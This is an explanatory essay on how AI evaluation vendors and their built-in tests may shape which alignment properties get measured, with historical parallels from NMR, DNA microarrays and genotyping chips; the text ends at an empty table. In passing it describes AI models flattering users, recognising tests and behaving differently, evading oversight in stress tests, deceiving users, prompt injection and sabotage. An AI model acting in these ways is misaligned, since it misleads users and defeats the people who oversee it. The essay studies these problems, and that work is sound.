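# How commercial tool vendors could shape which AI alignment properties get measured

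## Alignment measurements and the companies that sell tools for them

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and much of it depends on measurement. Developers and regulators want to know whether a model is honest, whether it flatters its users, and whether it accepts correction. These are alignment properties, meaning features of a system's aims or conduct that bear on whether it does what people intend. None of them has a natural unit, so somebody has to decide what counts as an instance, write a test that could bring one out, and turn the result into a number or a finding.

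Tool vendors now sell software or services for every stage of that work, including testing, monitoring, interpreting and steering AI models. If customers use a product without changing it, the vendor's choice of what to include determines what they measure. How far this happens with alignment properties is an open question, and answering it requires some understanding of how measurements are made.

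### From an idea to a number

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to tell users what they want to hear. Researchers have measured it in many ways and published disagreements about most of them, so it is a good case to follow from start to finish.

Measuring sycophancy requires a definition, and several are in use. A popular one, from Sharma and colleagues, is giving answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones, which presupposes that a true answer exists. Cheng and colleagues proposed a broader concept, social sycophancy, which is the excessive preservation of a user's positive self-image. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* that people now ask chatbots about relationship problems and moral dilemmas, which have no answer key. A vendor that adopts the narrower definition will build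 a test about facts, and a model can pass that test while still flattering users about their relationships.

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found five approaches to measuring sycophancy. Some testers give the user a persona and check whether the model's answers shift towards it. Others ask "Are you sure?", plant misleading keywords, pair an image with a false statement, or have a second model label the outputs. Each approach can confuse sycophancy with other behaviour. A persona test, for instance, may count ordinary personalisation as flattery. None of the methods they reviewed measured whether people perceive the behaviour as sycophantic.

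Small details of a benchmark's wording can substantially change its results. In SycEval, a benchmark with fixed test items and a scoring rule, a model answers a question and then receives a scripted objection at one of four strengths, from a bare "I think you are wrong" to a fake citation. In another version, the objection comes before the model has answered. SycEval's designers reported that models gave way more often to the early objections (61.75% against 56.52% on a set of mathematics problems) and attributed the gap to timing. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that the early objections had to name a rival answer, while the two mildest late ones named none. They added a late objection that named one, and this change alone raised the share of replies that followed the user by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. When both scripts named an answer, the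 timing effect reversed in three of the five set-ups they tried. They tested small open models, whereas SycEval's were proprietary, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the flaw in the script affects every model scored with it.

Someone then has to choose how many replies to collect from the model for each item. Gupta and colleagues collected 20. If a model gives in in a fifth of its replies, its most likely reply is still to hold firm, so a test that records only that reply will show no sycophancy.

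The grader is the rule, person or model that decides whether an output passes. For multiple-choice questions, a simple rule can compare letters. Free text usually goes to a second language model, which needs some way to tell flattery from deserved agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) labels every user claim in advance for its validity, its stakes and how open the matter is, so that the grader can tell when agreement was appropriate. The instruction that tells a model how to format its reply can also change the result, even though it is there only to make grading easier. When Gupta and colleagues moved a version of that instruction from the objection to the original question, one model gave in to the objection 19.0 points more often and another 7.8 points less often, on the same items.

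The last step is scoring, where somebody decides which results to combine. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built an automatic classifier for sycophancy in conversations where people sought personal guidance. It assessed willingness to push back, holding a position under challenge, praise in proportion to merit, and frankness. According to results that Simon Willison, a software developer, quoted on his weblog in May 2026, the rate of sycophancy was 9% overall, 38% in conversations about spirituality and 25% in those about relationships. Scores from this method and SycEval are not comparable, but SycEval's questions come from mathematics and medicine, so a test built only from them could not have found the high rates in spirituality and relationships. Grouping behaviours into categories can also hide a property. A public *Alignment Leaderboard* covers 37 behaviours in six categories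 and puts sycophancy under honesty, along with admitting uncertainty and not making things up, so any single score for honesty would combine them.

None of these choices is improper, and someone has to make them. When a test is built into a product, the vendor makes them unless the customer does.

### Scope, accuracy and whether a test fits its name

Gupta and colleagues found a problem of accuracy, or how well a test measures its target. A separate problem is scope, or which properties anyone measures at all. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and had to withdraw it because it was too sycophantic. *Expanding on sycophancy*, OpenAI's account of the episode, reports that offline evaluations "generally looked good" and that the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while,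 and some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, so more accurate versions of the tests it did run would not have helped. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* contrasts the missing evaluation with the company's public promise of "rigorous measurement".

The episode shows what can go wrong when the usual tools do not measure a property that matters (a blind spot). OpenAI describes the gap as one in its own review process, so the episode is not evidence about vendors.

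Vendors mainly influence which alignment properties get measured, and this is harder to check than how well a property is measured. Gupta and colleagues could audit SycEval because its templates and a numerical result were published. If nobody measures a property, there is no result to audit.

A construct is something that nobody can measure directly, such as intelligence or honesty. A test has construct validity to the extent that it measures the construct it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, warns that a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading when a test's validity is low.

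How would anyone know? *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) goes back to two criteria from psychology. Tests of the same property should agree with one another (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other properties (discriminant validity). The simplest mathematical version treats each test score *x* as

*x = λf + e*

where *f* is the hidden property, *λ* is how strongly the test responds to it, and *e* is everything peculiar to that test, errors included. One test alone cannot separate *f* from *e*. Several can, provided that their peculiarities are independent. Five tests built from one vendor's template share the template's quirks, and they may agree with one another for that reason.

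Rehani and colleagues put a definition of sycophancy through this kind of check. They began with nine possible dimensions and 30 statements for people to rate, such as whether a chatbot showed excessive flattery. After three studies with 877 participants, they had eight statements in three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Chatbots told to flatter scored higher than chatbots told to challenge the user, which is good evidence that the scale responds to something real. The evidence that it separates sycophancy from other traits is weaker. Sycophancy ratings were consistently linked with empathy ratings, so a high score may partly reflect warmth. The researchers also removed their statements about sincerity because these caused statistical problems, although two of the five dictionaries they consulted include insincerity in their definitions.

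Poor validity can affect which properties get measured. Suppose a product's "honesty" score actually tracks how many facts a model knows. Honesty then goes unmeasured, and the label gives the customer less reason to look for another test.

### Who makes the tools

Some vendors offer evaluation frameworks, which run tests on a model, record the outputs and score them. Confident AI, a San Francisco start-up, gives away a framework called DeepEval and sells a cloud platform around it, according to YesPress' promotional profile *Confident AI wants to be the Pytest for large language models* (2026). (OpenAI has bought the maker of another framework, Promptfoo.) Confident AI's companion product, DeepTeam, attacks a model to test for more than 40 types of vulnerability. This list saves users a great deal of work, but a user who runs it unaltered learns only about those types.

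Monitoring platforms, such as LangChain's LangSmith, track models after release. LangChain says more than 7,000 organisations run, test or govern AI agents on LangSmith (TrustList, *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation to build out LangSmith*).

Leaderboards rank models against each other. The best known, Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, that asked people which of two answers they preferred. It has since added measures of factuality and of performance as an agent. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) describes the Alignment Index that Arena released in October 2026, which is meant to capture how AI departs from human values in real use. Preference votes are an awkward basis for such an index because they may reward sycophancy. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work in which human raters favoured agreeable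 answers over correct ones.

Red-teaming firms attack models to find out how they fail. *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship* (Dina, 2026) reports that Alice, an Israeli company formerly called ActiveFence, spent eight years cataloguing the worst material on the internet and now uses that archive against AI models. The archive should be very good for finding abuse and malicious prompts. It seems less obviously useful for testing sycophancy, though this is an inference from the company's history, not a finding about its tests. Coval, a narrower specialist, tests voice agents by simulating calls and raised $28 million in June 2026, according to *Coval raises $28M to stress-test AI voice agents* (Dina, 2026).

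Other vendors supply the human judgement that tests and training depend on. Mercor, the largest company discussed here, provides human experts and ratings. It is also moving into the evaluation of AI agents, according to the headline of Riley (2026), *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation to enterprises*. Lakera makes guardrails, software that checks a model's inputs or outputs in use and blocks or flags some of them. Goodfire works on interpretability, which tries to read a model's internal activity, and on steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering that activity while the model runs.

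Recent funding rounds give a rough idea of the money involved.

| Company | Main business | Latest reported round | Valuation | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Human experts and ratings | $750 million, November 2026 | $20 billion | Riley |
| Arena | Leaderboard and paid evaluations | $200 million, October 2026 | $3.1 billion | *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* |
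| LangChain | Monitoring and evaluation platform | $300 million | $3 billion | TrustList |
| Alice | Red-teaming | $140 million, August 2026 | Disputed: $700 million to about $1 billion | Dina |

Those four rounds total about $1.4 billion, more than half of it Mercor's. Arena had annualised revenue of $30 million at the time of its previous round, which Roof and Drew reported in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. By June 2026 its paid evaluation service had brought that to $100 million, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. These figures reflect investors' hopes for testing and monitoring of every kind, including whether a coding assistant writes working code. They do not show how much anyone spends on measuring alignment properties, which could be a small part of the total.

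Many toolmakers do not sell their tools. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, maintains a free evaluation framework called Inspect. According to PaperNotes' summary *AgentMisalignment*, academics used Inspect to build nine tasks that measure how readily AI agents depart from what their deployers intend. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, keeps a catalogue called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention and scores them for overreach and for deception. AI developers also release free tools, such as Anthropic's Petri, which uses one AI model to probe another for misbehaviour.

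Some alignment tests are far more elaborate than asking a chatbot whether it is sure of its answer. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that researchers give a model a goal and access to tools or sensitive information, then introduce conflicting instructions, a threat of shutdown or a chance to evade oversight. These are stress tests, and they do not measure how often a model behaves badly in ordinary use.

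Free tools are also limited in scope. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) surveyed how organisations other than the developer assessed advanced AI as of December 2025. Assessors of all kinds concentrated on what models can do and, increasingly, on tendencies such as deception. They paid comparatively little attention to how companies govern risk, to safety culture, or to controls across the whole platform. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out assessments, so they have an interest in more assessment, but that gives them no obvious reason to misdescribe what assessors cover now.

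### What would count as evidence

The central question is whether vendors' products, prices, contracts and customers determine which alignment properties people measure. AI measurement has documented blind spots, but much of the argument that vendors cause them is still conjecture.

If measurements of a property became common soon after a popular product included it, while equally important properties outside the product were still rarely measured, the product probably contributed to the change. Comparing teams that use a vendor's tests as supplied with similar teams that write their own would give stronger evidence. A difference in what the two groups measure would suggest that the tools influenced the choice, at least if the teams had not picked their tools to suit interests they already had. Records of product decisions would also help, especially if they showed a vendor dropping a workable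 test because no customer would pay for it.

Other findings would count against vendor influence. If university groups and government institutes fail to measure the same properties as commercial customers, then difficulty or fashion is a better explanation. Products may also follow research. Sycophancy looks like an example, since researchers were publishing measurements of it by 2022 and Arena's Alignment Index came out in 2026. The set of properties measured can also shrink without a vendor's involvement. Rehani and colleagues, working at the University of Toronto on a public grant, dropped sincerity from their scale for statistical reasons.

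## What historians and sociologists found about instrument makers

Chemistry, physics and biology have relied on commercial instruments for much longer than AI alignment has. Historians and sociologists have studied how those instruments spread, who improved them, and what happened to the research that used them. Their cases can show that toolmakers have helped redirect a science before, which makes a similar effect in AI plausible but does not establish it.

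### Nuclear magnetic resonance

Chemists use nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) to work out the structure of molecules. They put a sample in a strong magnetic field and record the radio frequencies that its atomic nuclei absorb, which shift slightly depending on the neighbouring atoms. The technique came from physics. In the early 1950s, Varian Associates of Palo Alto, California, was the only company that made and sold the machines. Its biggest potential market was organic chemists, few of whom knew the physics.

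Timothy Lenoir and Christophe Lécuyer's *Instrument Makers and Discipline Builders* (1995) credits Varian with helping to build the scientific field that bought its products. Reinhardt's *A Lead User of Instruments in Science* (2006) describes how chemists inside and outside the company contributed. James Shoolery, a chemist employed by Varian, did research with its nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) machines and publicised it, sometimes in advertisements. John Roberts, an organic chemist at the California Institute of Technology, gave lectures and wrote textbooks that helped other chemists to adopt NMR. Chemists who cooperated with manufacturers got access to one-of-a-kind instruments. In return, they provided design ideas and spent some of their grant money on developing the instruments.

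The machines changed what chemists studied. Before the 1950s, chemists worked out a structure by breaking the compound down with chemical reactions and by burning samples and measuring the products. Research groups could spend decades on one complicated molecule. NMR and other physical instruments made the job much faster, and chemists took up new problems, such as the three-dimensional shapes of molecules and the compounds that exist only briefly in the middle of a reaction. The instruments also contributed to the decline of the older work of characterising materials, which Reinhardt says nearly disappeared.

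Funders' priorities changed too. In 1953, a report for the National Science Foundation, which distributes federal research money, listed fundamental ideas among American chemistry's greatest needs. By 1962, the chairman of the foundation's chemistry panel was writing that a department without the new instruments could not "pretend to be supporting modern chemical research".

Varian was only partly responsible for all this. Reinhardt stresses that new theories of chemical structure arrived at the same time as the instruments, and that each made the other more credible. Roberts had his own aims, and from the mid-1960s he worked with a manufacturer on new instruments for carbon-13 and later nitrogen-15, two less common kinds of nucleus. A Virginia Tech thesis, *Instruments and Domains of Knowledge* (2002), follows NMR through the *Journal of Organic Chemistry* from 1956 to 1969 and treats the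 spectrometer's identity as negotiated between chemists and Varian.

### Instruments that cross between fields

Some instruments are useful in so many places that no single science or industry controls them. *A fresh look at instrumentation* (Joerges and Shinn, 2001) calls the work of designing them "research-technology". Its main example is the modern ultracentrifuge, which spins samples at very high speeds. Jesse Beams, a physicist at the University of Virginia, developed it between the 1930s and the 1950s, while sponsoring two firms, advising four others and working for the military. Medical researchers used it to study viruses, engineers used it to test the strength of thin films, and the Manhattan Project tried using it to separate isotopes.

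In *The transverse science and technology culture* (2002), Shinn and Joerges explain why the design spread so widely. Beams designed the machine for many possible users instead of one customer, and those users could take it apart and rebuild whatever they needed. The opposite is a black box, a device whose workings its users cannot see. The ultracentrifuge also gave people in unrelated fields a shared vocabulary, and they began to describe microbes, isotopes and thin films in terms of rotational speed. Shinn and Joerges value this because it let specialists understand one another. A shared vocabulary could also make it harder to notice things it has no words for, though that is an inference from the case. In a later book, *Research-Technology and Cultural Change* (2007), Shinn adds cases from spectroscopy and computer simulation in which instruments broke down boundaries between sciences.

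Joerges and Shinn make broad claims for these instruments, including that they drive science, industry and the technical work of governments. But they accept that many instruments develop within a single science or industry. In AI, an open evaluation framework such as Inspect, which anyone can take apart and adapt, fits their description better than a hosted product with a fixed list of tests.

The line between a company and a university can also be hard to find. Mody (2006), in *Instruments of Commerce and Knowledge*, studies the scanning tunnelling microscope and the atomic force microscope, which map a surface by moving a very fine probe across it. Defenders of corporate involvement in academic research say it makes universities respond faster to society's needs, while critics say it deprives society of an independent voice. Mody argues that both sides take for granted a boundary that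 research communities continually redraw. Arena is a similar case in AI. It began as a university project, so it may be impossible to say whether a vendor or a university chose what its leaderboard measures.

### Standardised packages

An instrument spreads more easily if it comes with a theory about what its readings mean. The sociologist Joan Fujimura made this point about cancer research in the 1980s, when many laboratories began studying oncogenes. She called the combination of theory and techniques a standardised package. The theory was that changes in normal genes cause cancer, and the techniques were recombinant DNA methods for cutting, copying and joining genetic material, which had by then become fairly routine.

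Laboratories could use the techniques to look for what the theory described. A tumour virologist and a molecular biologist could both adopt this package of theory and techniques without giving up their existing interests, and they could compare their results. Fujimura also observed that scientists prefer problems they can do with the staff, skills and money they have. A package makes many problems doable at once, so scientists adopt it, and approaches to the same disease that lack a package look less attractive even if nobody has refuted them.

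Alignment tests have a similar structure. For example, a definition of sycophancy, a script of objections and an automatic grader form a package that a new team can adopt in an afternoon. Such packages may have drawn researchers away from other properties, though this is conjecture. Fujimura's account gives a reason to examine the definition as well as the software, because the two spread together.

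### DNA microarrays

The most detailed case of a company's tool changing academic research is the DNA microarray, a small piece of glass carrying thousands of DNA sequences at known positions. Genetic material from a sample sticks to matching sequences, and a scanner reads fluorescent labels to show which genes are active.

Lenoir and Giannella (2006), in *The emergence and diffusion of DNA microarray technology*, traced DNA microarrays to Affymax, a California start-up that wanted to speed up drug discovery. Its scientists borrowed the light-based method used to make computer chips and built large numbers of short protein fragments, called peptides, on glass. They moved to DNA partly because the same number of manufacturing steps could produce far more sequences. The method takes one step for each possible building block at each position in the chain. Peptides have 20 building blocks, so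 40 steps are enough to make every chain of two units, which is 20² or 400 sequences. DNA has only four, so 40 steps are enough to make every chain of ten units, which is 4¹⁰ or just over a million. Manufacturing efficiency therefore helped determine what the instrument measured. Stephen Fodor, who led the work, was eager to concentrate on DNA, and the project became a separate company, Affymetrix.

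Federal money supported both Affymetrix and the researchers who used its technology. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave the company a $2.5 million grant for 1992 to 1995, with a Stanford biochemist among the co-investigators. In 1994, a federal programme for new technology awarded $31.5 million to a consortium led by Affymetrix, of which $21.5 million went directly to the company. Later, the NIH gave research institutions grants to buy the technology and funded workshops on how to use it.

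Lenoir and Giannella examined 130 articles on microarrays published before 1999. Stanford had 42 authorships, Affymetrix had 41 and the NIH had 22, while no other organisation had more than 10. Early authors generally had a connection with Affymetrix, and the organisations that published first later tended to receive the most federal grants for microarray research. Lenoir and Giannella compare this to the feedback that entrenches a technology company after an early success.

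The tool spread beyond that circle. Counted field by field, citations to the 130 articles rose from 146 in 1996 to 3,830 in 2002, in fields including cancer research, plant science and immunology. Experiments produced so much data that biologists had to recruit statisticians and computer scientists, some of whom made microarray analysis a research topic in its own right. Lenoir and Giannella write that in certain fields microarrays "made genetics more relevant". The tool therefore changed which questions people asked, as well as how quickly they answered them.

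Lenoir and Giannella regard this as a productive exchange. Knowledge moved both ways between universities and Affymetrix. Academics advised the company and appeared on its patents, its product gave universities new research to do, and that research led to better arrays and more companies. Earlier, economists had mostly studied inventions that move from universities to companies, and research on corporate sponsorship in biomedicine had concentrated on its harms.

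Scientists could also build a microarray system instead of buying the commercial product. Patrick Brown's laboratory at Stanford posted full instructions for a different kind of system, which cost a university about $60,000 in 1999. Nearly half of the scientists who used microarrays had built their systems locally from plans like these. Home-made systems were less reliable and had fewer applications overall, but Brown's method could use DNA that nobody had sequenced, whereas Affymetrix needed to know a gene's sequence before it could put the gene on a chip.

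This is strong evidence that a commercial tool can change academic agendas, but weaker evidence that the change was good for the range of things people studied. Counts of papers, citations and grants show which research grew, but they leave out any projects that biologists abandoned to work with microarrays. Lenoir and Giannella also picked the microarray because it had a broad and significant impact, so we can't use it to estimate how often a company's tool has this effect.

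### Users who invent their own improvements

Manufacturers do not seem to have decided what scientists could measure with two types of instrument, Auger and ESCA, because users invented most of the new things those instruments could do. Riggs and von Hippel (1994), in *Incentives to Innovate and the Sources of Innovation*, studied 64 innovations in these instruments, which analyse the surface chemistry of solid materials. Users developed 82% of the 17 improvements that gave an instrument a new capability, 48% of the 23 improvements in sensitivity, resolution or accuracy, and 13% of the 24 improvements in convenience or reliability (von Hippel, 2005, *Users’ Low-Cost Innovation Niches*). Manufacturers developed the rest.

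Users made most of the changes that let the instruments measure new things, manufacturers made most of the changes that made existing measurements easier, and the two shared the improvements in accuracy. For example, users were the first to modify the instruments to image tiny magnetic regions in a material, and manufacturers were the first to computerise the adjustments. This is the strongest historical evidence against the idea that vendors control what gets measured.

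Von Hippel's explanation is that information is often "sticky", meaning hard to transfer in a usable form. Users know what they need and under what conditions, and manufacturers know how to build things, so each tends to invent what its own knowledge makes easy. One of his examples is a machine that used a camera to place components on circuit boards. It worked in the developers' laboratory but kept failing in the factory. The factory had sent sample boards that happened to be green, but some boards on the production line were light yellow, and the camera could not make out the metal patterns on them. The factory's staff knew that the colours varied but had no idea that it mattered, so the machine failed even though nobody had been careless.

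Von Hippel acknowledges another possible explanation, which is that new capabilities may be less profitable than improvements to existing ones, giving manufacturers less reason to work on them. A study of 24 inventory systems that the electronics company NEC developed jointly with Seven-Eleven Japan controlled for expected profit and still found that the user did more of the design when the user's knowledge was hard to transfer. But shop inventory systems are quite different from scientific instruments, and for instruments the two explanations have not been separated.

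The sample also includes only 17 new capabilities and doesn't show how many people went on to use them. A modification in one laboratory does little for others until someone shares the design or a manufacturer adds it to the product. Riggs and von Hippel found that users' innovations tended to have high scientific importance, while manufacturers' tended to have high commercial importance. A manufacturer could therefore play little part in inventing new measurements and still strongly influence which ones become common.

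### Undone science

Von Hippel's inventors had laboratories and the skill to modify an instrument, but many people who need a measurement have neither. *Undone Science* (2010), by Scott Frickel, David Hess and colleagues, describes research that some group needs but that institutions leave unfunded, incomplete or ignored.

One of their cases concerns people who live beside refineries and chemical plants. When the smell was bad, residents collected air for a few minutes with cheap samplers built from plastic buckets. Regulators judged air quality by averages over much longer periods. The samplers worked and the readings were real, but the readings counted for little under the official standards because a short peak can disappear in a long average.

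The concept of undone science adds to the study of instruments by treating missing research as something with causes, such as who has money and whose standards count. It also gives researchers a way to look for gaps that leave no trace in publications, by finding people who asked for a measurement and did not get it. Focusing on these people narrows the concept, since most things that nobody measures do not matter to anyone. An alignment property counts as undone science only if an identifiable group needs it measured, such as people who rely on a chatbot for relationship advice and cannot find out how much it flatters them.

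### How a tool narrows or widens a field

No single study follows an instrument all the way from design to neglected questions, but the cases can be combined into a plausible sequence.

1. **A maker decides what the tool will detect.** Manufacturing costs can affect the choice, as they did at Affymetrix, and so can gaps in what the maker knows about its users, as with the yellow circuit boards.
2. **A small group gets the tool early.** Its members publish first, and their papers show everyone else what the tool is for. In the microarray case, these organisations also tended to win more of the later grants.
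3. **The tool becomes easy to adopt.** Textbooks and courses teach people to use it, and a theory explains why its readings matter. Problems that suit the tool become more doable than problems that do not.
4. **Funders and departments begin to expect it.** By 1962 this had happened with physical instruments in chemistry. A researcher who works without the tool now has some explaining to do.
5. **Somebody needs a measurement that the tool cannot make.** If that person can modify the instrument or persuade the maker to do so, the field widens, as it did with carbon-13. If not, the question may go unanswered for a long time.

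Narrowing and widening can happen together, and they look much the same for the first four steps. An increase in papers that use a tool is compatible with either. They differ at the last step, which depends on whether users can open up the instrument, whether they have the skills and money to change it, and whether anyone will accept the result.

### Where AI is different

AI evaluation differs from these cases in at least three ways. The differences are well established, but their effects on which alignment properties get measured are mostly conjecture.

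The first is cost. Even a home-made microarray system cost tens of thousands of dollars, but copying evaluation software costs almost nothing. A researcher who thinks a test misses something can often rewrite it, much as Gupta and colleagues did when they added an objection to SycEval's script. This ought to favour users who invent new capabilities, and it gives vendors less control over what gets measured than Affymetrix had. But the price of commercial arrays also gave biologists a reason to build their own, and a biologist who builds an array has to decide what goes on it. A free product with a ready-made list of tests removes that reason, which makes the list more tempting for people who don't already know what they want to measure.

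Ownership matters more in AI than it did in biology. A biologist could usually study yeast or a tumour sample without permission from the company that made the microarray or from anyone who owned the organism's genes. The most capable AI models belong to their developers, who decide whether outsiders see only the model's replies or its internal activity as well. Some properties can be tested through replies alone, but most interpretability and steering tools need internal access, so an outside user may have a good tool and be unable to use it on these models. This tends to narrow the range of properties that get measured, though it gives power to developers more than to tool vendors. Developers also have the staff to write their own tests, so they should depend less on a vendor's list than a small company does. Outsiders can try new measurements on models whose internals anyone can download,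 but the results may not hold for the models that most people use.

The last difference has no real counterpart in the historical cases. Publishing a way to measure a gene's activity does not change that activity, but a developer can train a model on a test, or on similar tasks, until the score improves. Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use. In both cases the score stops reflecting the property, which can then go unmeasured even though the result is good.

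The most popular tests are the most exposed to this, since developers have the strongest reason to do well on them. That could hurt a dominant vendor. Chemists could keep using a good NMR method for decades, but an alignment test may stop being useful within a few generations of models, and each replacement gives someone a chance to measure something new. It could equally help the vendor, because one obvious defence is to keep test items secret, and users cannot modify a test they are not allowed to see.

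## How built-in tests decide what is measured

An alignment evaluation framework usually comes with ready-made tests. Genotyping chips, which geneticists use to read differences between people's DNA, have something similar called fixed content. This is the list of differences a chip can detect. The manufacturer chooses the list before anyone buys the chip, and the buyer of a standard chip cannot add to it.

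The chip is the best-documented case of fixed content affecting a science. Rajagopalan and Fujimura (2018), in *Variations on a Chip*, reconstructed its history from archives, interviews and fieldwork at five American laboratories and research institutes. (Joan Fujimura also came up with the idea of standardised packages.)

### How a genotyping chip reads DNA

A single nucleotide polymorphism, or SNP, is a position in the genome where people differ by one letter of DNA, so some might have an A where others have a G. A genotyping chip is a microarray of DNA sequences, called probes, each 20 to 25 letters long. A donor's DNA sticks to a probe only if the letters match perfectly. Each SNP has its own set of overlapping probes, and the pattern of matches and mismatches shows which letter the donor has.

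If a chip has no probes for a SNP, it gives no reading for that position. The gap is easy to miss because the researcher still receives hundreds of thousands of good readings for other positions.

Rajagopalan and Fujimura put a chip's capacity at about a million SNPs, out of an estimated 10 million common ones and many millions of rarer ones. Designers stretched this capacity by using some SNPs as stand-ins for their neighbours. People inherit DNA in blocks, so the SNPs on a short stretch of chromosome tend to come as a set, called a haplotype. If almost everyone in a reference sample who has an A at one position has a T at the next, a researcher who reads the A can infer the T without a probe for it. Geneticists call the measured SNP a tag SNP. With tag SNPs, a chip that carries a tenth of the common SNPs can capture much more than a tenth of the common variation.

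This only works if the donor's blocks resemble those in the reference sample. Chromosomes exchange segments each generation, which gradually breaks up the blocks. Population geneticists believe that the people who settled other continents descend from small groups that left Africa, and that their blocks have stayed longer as a result. People with African ancestry tend to have shorter blocks, so each tag SNP represents fewer neighbours and a chip needs more tag SNPs to cover the genome equally well.

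### Two chips and the Yoruba sample

Both leading manufacturers relied on HapMap, a publicly funded international project that catalogued these blocks. Its first phase used DNA from 45 people in Tokyo, 45 Han Chinese people in Beijing, 90 Yoruba people in Ibadan, Nigeria, and 90 Utah residents with northern and western European ancestry.

Affymetrix released its 500K chip in September 2005, with 500,000 SNPs chosen from HapMap's list "quasi-randomly" on the basis of technical performance. Its rival Illumina chose about 300,000 SNPs for the HumanHap300 chip, using the haplotypes found in the Utah sample. When HapMap researchers compared the two, the Affymetrix chip did better on the Yoruba sample, but both worked best on the Utah sample. The researchers concluded that both chips badly underrepresented the variation of people with African or Asian ancestry.

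Illumina's result is unsurprising, given how it chose its SNPs. The Affymetrix result is more instructive because the company had not picked its SNPs to suit any particular group. Probes scattered across the genome without regard to ancestry still miss more variation where the blocks are short, so a neutral selection rule can produce an instrument that measures some people much less well than others.

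Designers also left SNPs off the chips if they "behaved poorly", meaning they kept giving inconclusive readings. This was reasonable, since a bad reading is worse than none, but whether a SNP is easy to read has no obvious connection with whether it matters for disease. Vendors might likewise leave alignment properties that are hard to grade out of commercial products, though this is conjecture.

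A laboratory prominent in HapMap then spent several years redesigning the chip with Affymetrix. The team worked out how many probes each SNP needed, removed the redundant probes, and filled the space with tag SNPs and other markers. It used the Yoruba sample as its benchmark because it was the most genetically diverse sample available. The new chip, the 6.0, came out in spring 2007 with nearly a million SNPs. One of its designers told Rajagopalan and Fujimura that it captured about 70% of the haplotypes in the Yoruba sample, compared with 40% for the 500K.

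Those percentages come from one interview with someone who worked on the redesign. The team had also chosen SNPs that varied within the HapMap groups and then tested the chip on one of those groups, so 70% may be too high for other African populations. Other researchers thought the 6.0 was more inclusive but still limited for people outside the few groups that had given DNA to HapMap.

The gap mattered because geneticists used these chips to look for the causes of disease. In a genome-wide association study, they compare the variants of people who have a disease with those of people who do not. If a variant contributes to the disease but no SNP on the chip tracks it, the study will probably miss it. The team behind the redesign argued that using the old chips on people without European ancestry would make such variants harder to find. Rajagopalan and Fujimura explain how the gap arose, but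 they do not count the variants that studies missed.

### Who chose the variants

Affymetrix and Illumina shared these decisions with a public funder and with researchers. The US National Human Genome Research Institute helped fund both companies' chips. It also funded rival technologies, including some that were not chips, because its advisory council was concerned about "prematurely crowning" a winner. HapMap researchers compared the options and preferred Affymetrix and Illumina for their speed, accuracy and ease of use. Many of these researchers later ran the first large disease studies, which helped secure both companies' lead.

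The chips also incorporated academic ideas. HapMap warned scientists in its guidelines not to treat its samples as representative of larger populations, but scientists began to use the Yoruba sample as a guide to Africa and the Utah sample as a guide to Europe. Rajagopalan and Fujimura argue that chip designs then reinforced the habit of sorting human variation by continent. Earlier geneticists had traced diseases through families, using markers that varied much more from person to person. Each SNP carried less information, but SNPs were plentiful and testing for them was easy to automate. As geneticists switched to SNPs, they also shifted from studying inheritance within families to studying differences between populations.

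The 6.0 chip and the HapMap reference data also came to depend on each other. HapMap data guided the chip's design, and researchers then used the chip, together with one from Illumina, to produce the next phase of HapMap. By inference, a variant missing from the chips is likely to be missing from data made with them, which makes the omission harder to discover. The same could happen in AI if developers train and test models on material from the same framework.

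Researchers were able to discover the gap in the early chips because HapMap gave them a catalogue to compare the chips against. The 40% figure was a share of that catalogue. There is no agreed catalogue of alignment properties, so an evaluation framework cannot be given a coverage score. The best available method is to compare the frameworks' lists with one another.

### Three lists of AI tests

Promptfoo is a commercial framework whose code stayed open source after OpenAI bought the company. Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* listed 157 built-in options in June 2026, most of which generate hostile or awkward prompts aimed at a particular weakness. Nearly two-thirds fall under security and access control (58) or compliance and law (42). Twelve are specifically for telephone companies, including one that checks what a chatbot tells customers about moving their number to another network. Only two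 are specifically for sycophancy, one testing for agreement with risky investment schemes and the other for agreement with mistaken medical assumptions.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) owns the Inspect collection and created it with two non-commercial partners, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. Outside contributors supply the tests, according to UK AISI's *Inspect Evals*. In June 2026, the collection's index, UK AISI's *Evals*, had about 70 entries for coding, many of them variants of the same benchmark. It had six under "scheming", which covers behaviour such as getting around oversight.

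In Petri, an AI model called the auditor receives a short description of a scenario, called a seed. The auditor invents a user, writes the instructions for the model being tested and talks with that model for up to 30 turns. A third model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each of a set of dimensions. Anthropic has handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see its results as neutral. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* reports more than 170 built-in seeds and 38 dimensions. An add-on called Dish runs the tests inside the software that surrounds a model in real use, and Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* lists the subjects of the add-on's default seeds.

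The table compares the three on seven properties. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page, so that the model follows them. In sabotage, a model deliberately spoils the work it is supposed to do.

| Property | Promptfoo | Inspect collection | Petri |
|---|---|---|---|
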